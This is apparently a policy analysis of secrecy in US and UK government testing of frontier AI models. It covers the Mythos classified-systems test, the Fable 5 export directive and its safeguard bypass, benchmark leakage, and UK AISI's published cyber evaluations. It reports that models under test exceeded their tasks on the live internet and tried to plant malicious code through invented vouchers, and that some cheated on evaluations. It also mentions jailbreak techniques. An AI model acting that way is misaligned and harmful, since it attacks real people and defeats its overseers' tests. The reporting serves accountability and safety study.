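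The argument also applies less well outside nuclear weapons. Private groups such as SecureBio use published science to write and grade virology tests. Even so, when CAISI and other government partners spent a week red-teaming Opus 4.6 on biology "in a national security context", Anthropic described the exercise in two sentences and gave no result. It did publish the results of the biology trials it had arranged privately. Secret knowledge of foreign weapons programs might explain the difference, but so might caution or the terms of an agreement.

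### Flaws that nobody has repaired

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours during a test. He attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Anthropic restricts Mythos to selected partners because the model is skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws.

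On 23 June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more modest account. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the test together, and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. The official added that this did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time.

| | Senator Warner | The unnamed official |
|---|---|---|
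| What Mythos did | Broke into systems | Identified vulnerabilities |
| How much it affected | "Almost all" classified systems | Highly sensitive systems, number not given |
| What took hours | Breaking in | Finding the flaws |
| Basis | What Rudd had told him | Not given |

The difference is large, because an attacker who finds a flaw must still write an attack that works on that system and get it past the defenders. The official's version is safer to rely on, since it claims less and Warner was relaying a conversation while arguing for mandatory testing. Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, later wrote that "it would be a mistake to read that literally", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. He added that the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions. By then people on social media had turned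 Warner's remark into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* found no official NSA statement about the test.

On either account, the transcripts would be extremely useful to a foreign intelligence service, and the government has every reason to classify them, along with any verdict that names a system. But both men disclosed a general verdict without identifying a flaw. A sentence from the NSA about the access conditions, such as whether the testers started inside the network, would have prevented much of the confusion.

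Most of this reason for secrecy disappears once a flaw is fixed, and the software industry has long had rules for when to publish. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a date for publication. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days. If a fix arrives in time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install it. Since 2025 it has also announced the affected product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw, while withholding the technical details. The deadline matters because a maker that could delay publication indefinitely would have less reason to fix the flaw quickly.

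Nobody outside the government can set such a deadline for a classified network. The public has no patch to install there, so the details are of little use to it. Congress would still benefit from knowing whether the repairs were made.

But classified networks run commercial software, so a flaw that Mythos finds in one may also exist in a hospital's. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, US agencies weigh telling the software's maker about such a flaw against keeping it secret for spying, law enforcement or military use. The process's charter, which the White House published in 2017, favours disclosure in most cases and calls for an annual review of the flaws that the government keeps secret. The NSA serves as the secretariat.

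Agencies sometimes keep a flaw secret because they want to use it, so a flaw described as "not yet repaired" can be one they have chosen not to have repaired. Individual decisions stay classified, but anyone can read the rules for making them, which is the division that critics of the August framework have requested.

AI may also change how long the wait should be. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic says more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities were found with an early version of Mythos between April and late May 2026. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. If models find flaws faster than programmers can repair them, 90 days may be too short. But other people's models can find the same flaws, so keeping them secret for longer is less safe.

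### Tasks that leak into training

If a test appears on the internet, developers may train the next model on it without meaning to, and the model can then recall answers it could not have worked out. For example, the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming skill, come from real projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A model receives a bug report and the surrounding code, and software checks whether its repair works. The original repairs are also on GitHub, so a developer that collects public code for training is likely to collect the answers.

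On 23 February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the test and said it had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The Decoder covered the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflated their scores. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty checks that rejected correct repairs, which lowered scores.

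Leaking a security test could cause a more dangerous error, because a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them. The model would then score below the threshold but remain just as able to attack real networks. Publishing the threshold creates a smaller version of this problem, because a developer could stop improving a model's measured cyber skill just below it.

These are good reasons to hide the current tasks and their answers. NIST seems to accept them even for ordinary testing, since *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service that will grade models on exclusive data. The reasons no longer apply once testers retire a task, and they don't apply to a general description of what a test measures. Testers can publish the design of a test and a few sample questions while keeping the rest private.

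The audit also supplies the best argument against secrecy. OpenAI could find the faulty checks because it could read them. A classified benchmark might contain just as many, and only cleared staff could notice them. Secrecy could also hide changes to thresholds. For one trial, in which experts used a model to write a virus protocol, Anthropic had planned to treat an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 as an important signal. It later lowered the figure to 1.8, which made the threshold harder to meet. The experts working with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, so the change didn't affect the result, but readers could see the change only because Anthropic had published both numbers.

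### Companies that volunteer information

A company that volunteers a model under the June order could hand over only the finished model. It could also tell the testers where it thinks the weak points are, as Anthropic did with CAISI and UK AISI, so that they do not spend three weeks looking for them. A developer that expects its list of weaknesses to be published will probably stop writing one. The order's confidentiality terms address this concern.

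The Frontier Model Forum sets out the industry's position in its report on third-party assessments. It says assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and developers should protect training data and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The Forum accepts that outsiders may be unable to repeat a test exactly if it relies on a company's private techniques or on systems the company cannot safely share. It also warns that detailed documentation of safeguards could help people exploit them, so commercial confidentiality can sometimes protect the public too.

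Aviation offers some support for the argument. Pilots report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA partly because it removes their names. NASA still publishes many of the reports, so it is possible to protect a source without keeping the findings secret. Removing names would work badly for frontier AI, because there are so few developers that most readers could guess which one a report described.

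The argument that secrecy encourages candour is strong for the information companies give testers, but much weaker for the test results. Developers already publish many scores themselves, including unflattering ones. They also have their own reasons to cooperate, and OpenAI has lobbied to preserve CAISI. A government could probably insist on publishing a short verdict without losing many of the companies that volunteer for testing, though nobody has tried this in the United States since the new process began.

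The companies' own publications are not a full substitute. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula (whose AI centre is unrelated to CAISI), found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, partly because Anthropic had used internal testing frameworks and proprietary methods.

Most of these secrets need protection only for a limited time. A launch date stops being secret at the launch, and a weakness in a filter matters less once the developer has fixed it. Training methods may stay valuable for years. A company may want to avoid embarrassment indefinitely, but the government should not keep findings secret for that reason.

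### What rivals could learn

A foreign government would study American test results to learn about the United States. The NSA both tests and uses frontier models. According to Infostart's *Lecsapott a veszélyesnek ítélt AI az amerikai kormányzati rendszer gyenge pontjaira* (2026), a Hungarian account based on Reuters reporting, the agency was already using Mythos in April. A detailed score for Mythos would therefore also be an estimate of what an American intelligence agency could do with it. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) relays a report that the NSA had lost access to the model by late June, which would interest a rival just as much.

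Infostart also reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has been scanning government code with Mythos, and that neither how much code it has scanned nor how severe the flaws are is public. A rival would like to know both, and could also learn from the threshold if it marks the point at which officials expect American defences to fail. The tasks may be the most sensitive part. If testers copied a technique from a foreign hacking group, publishing the task could show that group that American intelligence had been watching it.

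Much of the argument for secrecy fails once a model is on sale, because a foreign government can buy access and run its own tests. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the administration to object to the export restrictions, the Associated Press reported. They said the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they were right, a rival would learn little from a Mythos score that it couldn't learn from other models. The argument is stronger for unreleased models and versions without safeguards, which a rival cannot buy.

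Scores lose their value to a rival within months, as new models replace old ones, whereas an intelligence source may need protection for decades. Almost any fact might interest a rival, so officials who give this reason for secrecy should be able to explain, at least to a judge or a congressional committee, what the rival would learn and how it could use the information.

### How the reasons apply to each part

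The ratings below are judgements about typical cases. A nuclear test would justify more secrecy in almost every row.

| Part | Main reasons for secrecy | Strength | How long they last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access conditions | Candour; details of safeguards | Strong for technical details, weak for general terms | Until the developer fixes or replaces the safeguards |
| Tasks | Leakage into training; secret knowledge; intelligence sources | Strong | Until testers retire the task; indefinitely for nuclear tasks |
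| Elicitation methods | Misuse | Strong for ways around safeguards, moderate for the rest | Often months |
| Transcripts | Misuse; unrepaired flaws; secret knowledge | Very strong | Until repair for most cyber flaws; much longer for biology and nuclear weapons |
| Scores | Rivals | Weak for overall scores of released models, stronger for unreleased ones | Months |
| Threshold | Gaming by developers; rivals | Moderate | Until officials revise it |
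| Verdict | Unrepaired flaws; rivals | Weak, unless it identifies a vulnerable system | Until repair |
| Consequence | Candour, mainly over launch plans and customer names | Weak | Usually until launch; longer for customer names |

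## What keeping evaluation findings secret costs

Few critics of the 2026 process want the government to publish everything, and hardly any are asking for the evaluation transcripts. They mostly want it to disclose the general terms of access, the threshold, the verdict and the consequence. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that officials should hide details that would help someone carry out an AI-powered cyberattack, but objects that they have also hidden fairly safe information, such as the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one.

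### Mistakes that nobody corrects

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the June order lets the NSA director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has both the access and the technical knowledge to catch an error. The federation wants federally funded research centers to check the work.

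Liu's description is slightly too strong, because the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency help build the benchmark, and officials may show a developer its own assessment. But a developer can be relied on to challenge a mistake only when the NSA wrongly places its model above the threshold, since it may then lose a month of sales. It has no reason to object if the NSA wrongly places the model below the threshold, and nobody else knows enough to do so.

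Suppose the testers in the invented evaluation had skipped the week they spent building a scaffold and had found that the model solved only 14 of the 40 tasks, below the threshold of 20. The developer would have released the model on schedule. An outside evaluator could have seen from one published sentence about the method that the testers hadn't tried very hard, but if the method was classified, an attacker might be the first to discover the mistake.

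Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, compares the evaluation process with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits. In those fields, the government publishes criteria, takes public comments or keeps records that courts and independent experts can review. The comparison works better for criteria and verdicts than for the full record, because a transcript of a cyber evaluation would help hackers, while a published drug review seldom helps poisoners.

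### Buyers, insurers and state regulators

Cato sees a government test as a way to give the public a second opinion on the developer's safety claims. It argues that when something goes wrong, businesses that use a model need this opinion to help them work out whether they set the model up badly or the model itself was at fault. Cato also asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim could still be liable after the government had approved its model. A court would find this question harder to settle if the review record were classified, because the government could ask the judge to exclude the record.

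An insurer could use even a one-line finding from a government evaluation. If testers found that a commercially available model could break into a small company's network unaided, the insurer might require its customers to install security fixes within days rather than weeks. State regulators could use the findings too. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish summaries of their own catastrophic risk assessments, but a state official who doubts a summary has no federal result to compare it with.

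Hickok adds that many security professionals at companies that run critical infrastructure will not learn the results. Staff at the developers may not learn them either if they lack clearances.

Publishing results from the new process would meet only some of these needs. Cato wants assurance that models have no serious misalignment (goals or behavior their developers did not intend) and that people can keep control of them. The classified benchmark measures cyber ability, so it would not provide that assurance, but CAISI's unpublished assessments might come closer. Neither Cato nor Hickok gives an example of a buyer or insurer who changed a decision because of a published government test, so the extent of this harm is unknown.

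### Favouritism and retaliation

Early access to a frontier model is worth money because a security company that gets a model like Mythos a month before its rivals can find flaws in its customers' software first. By July, the White House had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations access to Mythos, and for OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to a CNBC report based on two people familiar with the matter. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that.

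Liu notes that the government has set no criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can assess whether an organisation qualifies. Cato argues that, as a result, people may suspect that a company was approved because it had political friends or restricted because it had political enemies.

Anthropic's case gives grounds for suspicion. The company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then designated it a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic sued, calling the designation retaliation. In March, a federal judge blocked parts of the designation while the case continued, and the government appealed.

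No one has shown that officials changed a partner list or a test result for political reasons. But officials who chose the partners fairly can't prove it without pointing to their criteria. They could publish those criteria without naming any customers. In its lawsuit, Protect Democracy also asks for the partners' names, which is a harder request to grant.

### Knowledge that does not spread

The science of evaluation is young, and it improves when researchers compare methods and repeat each other's work. If NSA testers discover that a common scoring method overstates a model's ability, they can't warn a university group that uses the same method unless someone writes an unclassified version of the finding.

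Giving more experts clearances would help, but slowly. More than four million Americans hold a clearance, but people who also know how to test language models are in short supply, and the government publishes no count of them. An agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor each application. In 2004 Congress set a target of 60 days on average for the fastest 90 percent of cases. In late 2024 the wait was about eight months for a new Top Secret clearance and between four and five months for a Secret one, according to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most federal background checks. At that rate, an expert who started the process on the day Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 would get a Top Secret clearance in February 2027.

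Many AI experts can't get a security clearance, because the US government grants clearances only to citizens, with limited exceptions, and a large share of the field comes from abroad. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, found that 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China, compared with 37 percent in the United States. Some of the researchers from abroad have since become citizens. People who get access to the most sensitive intelligence must submit related writing for government review before they publish it, for the rest of their lives, so an academic whose career depends on publishing might reasonably decline that access.

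Knowledge may also fail to spread inside the government. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, July 2026) reported an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

In June 2026, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw two commercial models on evidence that officials have not published. The Commerce Department acted under export-control law rather than through the new testing process, but this is still the clearest case so far of what happens when the government acts against a model without disclosing its reasons.

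On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. The US government, UK AISI and private groups had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

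At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes the letter as an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that a particular export needs a licence, and puts the deadline at roughly 90 minutes.

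Two news agencies saw copies of the letter and reported its reasoning differently. Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), said Lutnick noted a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg, in a report carried by Nigeria's News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), said he "gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary". The accounts can both be right if he named the danger the law covers but gave no evidence that these models posed it. That fits Anthropic's complaint, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had received only verbal evidence.

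The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

#### What the evidence was

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Axios that it does not disclose details of its security discussions with governments. Most of what the public knows about the report therefore comes from Anthropic, which wanted to resume selling the model.

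On 12 June, Anthropic described a demonstration in which the model had identified a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it added a more serious detail: in one case the model had also produced code showing how a flaw could be exploited. The first statement came within hours of the order, so the omission may have been innocent. But readers who could not see the Amazon report could not have noticed it at the time.

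Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, organised the security experts' open letter against the restrictions. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reported 126 signatures. The signatories argued that the bypass only let users review code for security flaws, which other models could also do, and that the suspension hurt defenders more than attackers. They wanted any AI rules to be based on scientific evidence, made democratically and enforced transparently.

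Stamos said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that the worry appeared to be Fable 5's ability to write a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw is real. Attackers can build on these demonstrations, but defenders also use them to understand what to fix. He said only the Mythos models could turn them into fully autonomous attacks.

In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic proposed four criteria for judging how serious a bypass is. Outsiders could check little of the Amazon case against them.

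| Criterion | What outsiders were told | What stayed closed |
|---|---|---|
| How far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Anthropic says weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws | The flaws and the prompts, so nobody outside could repeat the comparison |
| How many kinds of attack it helps with | Anthropic calls it narrow; the model found several flaws and wrote exploit code for one | What else Amazon or the government tried |
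| How much work is left for the attacker | Stamos says Fable 5 could not build a full attack on its own | How many attempts the researchers needed |
| How easy it is to find | Anthropic says it consisted essentially of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws | The exact wording |

The last row supports the government. Other people could easily find a method that simple, and Amazon found it within three days of the launch. Officials could also have reasoned that only the safeguards separated the public from a Mythos-class model, and that one early bypass made others likely. Anthropic itself thinks perfect resistance to such methods is probably impossible. This would be a respectable argument for a short suspension, but the government did not make it in public.

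#### How the restriction ended

On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex to a second letter. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) put their number at around 100. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He added that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards", but did not elaborate.

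He lifted the rest of the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The company had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases, though the filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick saying that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The word "approve" is odd because the president had signed an order four weeks earlier that disclaimed any preclearance requirement for new models.

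The remedy also raises a question about why the government issued the order. Lutnick's first letter concerned foreign military intelligence, but Anthropic responded with a better filter for all users. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that easing White House concern about people getting around the safeguards was the key to the reversal. Officials may have used the military danger as the legal basis for an order they wanted for a different reason, or the filter may have reduced both the military danger and the risk of people getting around the safeguards.

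Four members of the House, two from each party, had sent the Commerce Department 12 questions about this on 18 June. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, they asked what facts were behind the finding of military risk, who had done the technical evaluation, whether other models had the same ability, and whether Commerce had judged every model by the same standard. They also asked when officials had first raised concerns with Anthropic and whether officials had given the company a chance to fix the problem.

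Without answers, an outsider could not tell whether the government had overreacted, had punished a company it disliked, or had acted sensibly on intelligence it could not reveal. Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Because CAISI had been told to stop publishing, the public learned of this government assessment from Anthropic, which benefited from it.

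Some of the closed evidence may have been classified, especially if it involved foreign intelligence services, but much of it probably wasn't. Amazon cannot classify its own report and could have released a version once the new filter was in place. Reporters quoted from Lutnick's letters, and nobody reported a classification marking on them.

The suspension lasted 18 days and affected people outside the dispute. The NSA lost access to the latest Mythos version, which it had been using. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (National Law Review, 2026) advised companies to look for internal tools that might send requests to the models automatically. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. Nextgov reported that the lack of clarity about the directive had shaped how other developers approached their releases.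 Developers who don't know what triggered the order have to guess how to avoid a similar one.

### What earlier reviews of government secrecy found

Officials and commissions have complained about excessive classification for decades. The best-known review came from the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired. In 1997 the commission concluded that agencies too often used classification to keep the public from understanding how they made policy. It described secrecy as a form of regulation with drawbacks that the people imposing it rarely had to consider, and argued that officials would protect the most important secrets better if they had fewer to protect.

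Later estimates of overclassification are high but rough. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said that three-quarters of the classified material he read for it should not have been classified. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of classification was excessive. Both figures were personal judgements, not counts from a sample. In 2022 Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, wrote to two senators that flaws in the classification system were harming national security by slowing the sharing of information.

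The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel hears appeals from people whose declassification requests agencies have refused, and it has released more text in most of the documents it has reviewed. This shows that agencies often defend secrets that other officials with the same clearances consider unnecessary. People appeal when they think they can win, so these cases don't show how much material agencies overclassify in general.

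Carelessness and caution, however, explain a good deal of overclassification. In 2010 Congress told inspectors general to study the problem. The Defense Department's inspector general reported in 2013 that some information had been overclassified, but did not believe that officials had done this to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment.

These findings apply only partly to AI testing. They concern millions of documents of every kind, whereas a set of live cyber tasks is small and there is an unusually good case for keeping it secret. They also have little bearing on CAISI's unpublished reports, many of which seem never to have been classified.

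The incentives are more similar. An official may lose a career for releasing something harmful but will probably never be criticized for withholding something harmless. This imbalance is even greater for unclassified reports that an agency doesn't publish. Delay also does more harm in AI evaluation. A diplomatic cable may still interest historians after ten years, but a hospital will have no use for a 2026 model's score by then.

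### Whether cleared overseers can do the checking

Congressional committees, inspectors general and outside experts with clearances can oversee secret work that the public can't see. Defenders of classified testing can reasonably say that a democracy supervises its intelligence agencies the same way.

Classified AI findings do reach Congress. The NSA's director told Senator Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, about the Mythos test. Yet in August Warner was one of the five senators who wrote to ask which agencies would decide whether a model was a national security risk. Senators sometimes write public letters to apply pressure when they already know the answer, but this one suggests that private briefings had not covered the basics. The four House members offered to attend a classified meeting, so the need for secrecy did not justify leaving them without an answer.

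A determined committee can find out much more, but it can take years. The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff reviewed more than six million pages on the CIA's detention program and concluded that the agency had repeatedly given Congress inaccurate information. The committee began its study in 2009, after the program had ended, and published the summary in 2014. A review of a frontier model that took this long would come out after people had stopped using the model.

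Inspectors general, including the NSA's own, are closer to the work. They are good at finding out whether an agency followed its rules, but they rarely employ people who can judge whether a cyber benchmark measures what its designers think it does. Their independence has also weakened. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate those dismissed.

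Hickok objects that the June order gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, and requires no unclassified summary for lawmakers. She is right about the text, although the office has audit powers that don't depend on the order. She also says the public can't use freedom-of-information requests to get the criteria or results. The order doesn't suspend freedom-of-information law, but the government found 30 records and refused to release any of them, so her point is hard to dispute in practice.

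The defenders' best precedent is review by outside scientists with security clearances. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has advised the government on secret programs since 1960. In 2006 it reviewed the nuclear weapons laboratories' work on how plutonium ages inside warheads, and the government published its main conclusion, that most types of plutonium core would last at least a century. Congress could use that conclusion to debate whether to build a new factory for the cores, and publishing it did not reveal how to make one. The review worked because the scientists did not run the laboratories and could see the data. The order does not require a similar review of the cyber benchmark, though officials could arrange one under the clause that lets them share assessments with researchers "as appropriate".

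Defenders of secrecy also argue that publicity would distort the tests. An evaluator might soften a finding that could change a company's market value by billions of dollars, and the company has a strong incentive to lobby for softer wording. Ghaffary and Eastland give Anthropic's valuation as $965 billion, and the company had filed for a public share offering less than two weeks before the directive. Developers may also train for whatever score the newspapers report.

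The Fable 5 case suggests that secrecy does not remove these pressures. The public learned about the order within hours, mainly from the company affected. Anthropic's staff met with officials almost every day, and Lutnick held regular calls with the company. If anyone pressed the government's testers to change their findings during those two weeks, outsiders have no earlier published result to compare against.

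## What governments have published and what they left out

The British government regularly publishes results from the kind of cyber test that the United States now classifies. American officials have also released findings, including several about Chinese models. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published the results of a test of four popular chatbots. In every case the testers withheld some information. Their choices about what to release are the best evidence so far on whether a government can publish useful findings without giving attackers a method.

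### The 32-step attack

UK AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

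UK AISI published the number of attempts and the computing budget for each, which was up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A chart showed the model still making progress as the budget ran out, so an attacker with more money would probably do better. UK AISI also explained that its network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, and could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

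The post contains no prompts or transcripts, though it refers readers to a paper that describes the network more fully. An attacker would learn from it that Mythos Preview is good at breaking into networks, which Anthropic's decision to restrict the model had already suggested. For a hospital's security staff, the post would show that a badly maintained network was in more danger than a year earlier, and UK AISI recommended protections, starting with regular security updates.

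The result was soon out of date. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gave figures for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version Anthropic had saved at a different point in the model's development. It finished the attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier checkpoint had failed to complete, in three of ten. Both checkpoints had the same public name, so a government that restricts or clears a model by name can end up treating versions of quite different ability as one model.

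The May post also revealed UK AISI's internal February estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. UK AISI measured a task's length by the time a human expert would need to complete it. The previous November, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

UK AISI acknowledged weaknesses in this measurement. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test could no longer properly measure the best models. The NSA's classified benchmark could also become too easy for the best models, and a hospital that relied on its results would have no way to know.

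### An accident in July

In July 2026, some models that UK AISI was testing took action against real people. Its staff had set seven models to attack simulated networks across 122 runs, with the developers' cyber filters off and open internet access. In ten of those runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), a model went beyond its task on the live internet. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

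| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

These figures do not give a reliable rate for Mythos 5. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent (a model working by itself over many steps), and later agents reused material the first one had left online.

UK AISI admitted several mistakes. Some instructions were wrong, which led models to treat the task as impossible to finish by permitted means. Staff had allowed internet access because the risk had seemed acceptable with earlier models, and they had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. The actions began on 25 July, but nobody noticed until 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

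UK AISI told GitHub, which hosted the software project, before it told the public. UK AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had approached. UK AISI did not name the project or the users in its summary, but its technical report includes a sample of the agent's activity.

UK AISI wrote that it had not anticipated how far the behavior would go. The programmer Simon Willison, who reproduced the sample on his blog, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the disabled filters. Outsiders could dispute UK AISI's view only because it had published the access conditions.

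UK AISI disclosed the incident, although mistakes like these give an agency an obvious reason to keep quiet. It said it wanted others to learn from the incident. It planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and in October it published a further study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

### Conflicting evidence about Astra

On 28 September, UK AISI published the results of a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for similar behavior, this time entirely in simulation. AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. These attacks reach a victim through software the victim relies on.

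OpenAI had seemingly reached the opposite conclusion in its system card, which described Astra as less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, reports figures consistent with OpenAI's description. In another simulation, Astra drew 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol.

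Both findings can be right, because Astra may behave better than Sol across a wide range of ordinary work and worse in the kind of situation that UK AISI simulated. A customer who read only OpenAI's statement or only UK AISI's finding would think that Astra was simply better or simply worse behaved. With both, the customer can ask which test is closer to the work they have in mind.

### How UK AISI decides what to release

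The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is vague in public about what it releases. In 2024 it wrote that it still needed to work out with companies how much information would make outsiders trust its results without revealing its full testing method. It was also still developing its approach to telling developers about findings that might concern national security. It offers "many" of its tools and findings on its blog, which implies that it withholds others.

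In practice, UK AISI publishes a lot. It put out about 40 posts in the first ten months of 2026, some of them unflattering. One describes how an AI agent inside a closed test environment identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. Another, from July, reports that models had cheated in all of UK AISI's cyber capability evaluations, which matters to anyone using its earlier scores.

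UK AISI has even publicised a dangerous kind of finding, a way around AI safeguards. In February 2026 it introduced an automated technique for producing "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests, and said the technique worked against the best-defended systems. The previous year, it had argued for adapting the software industry's disclosure practices to AI safeguards.

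When the institute decides what to release, nobody outside can tell what it has left out. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes UK AISI describing a July comparison as its "first public analysis" of how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones at cyber tasks. Two Chinese open models performed about as well as closed models that were four to seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI either kept earlier comparisons private or calculated the 2025 gap afterwards.

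### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

In 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, followed in December by one of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2025) compared seven models on eight benchmarks covering cyber skills, programming, science and mathematics. It named every model and printed every score. The table below shows some of the scores as percentages of tasks solved.

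| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

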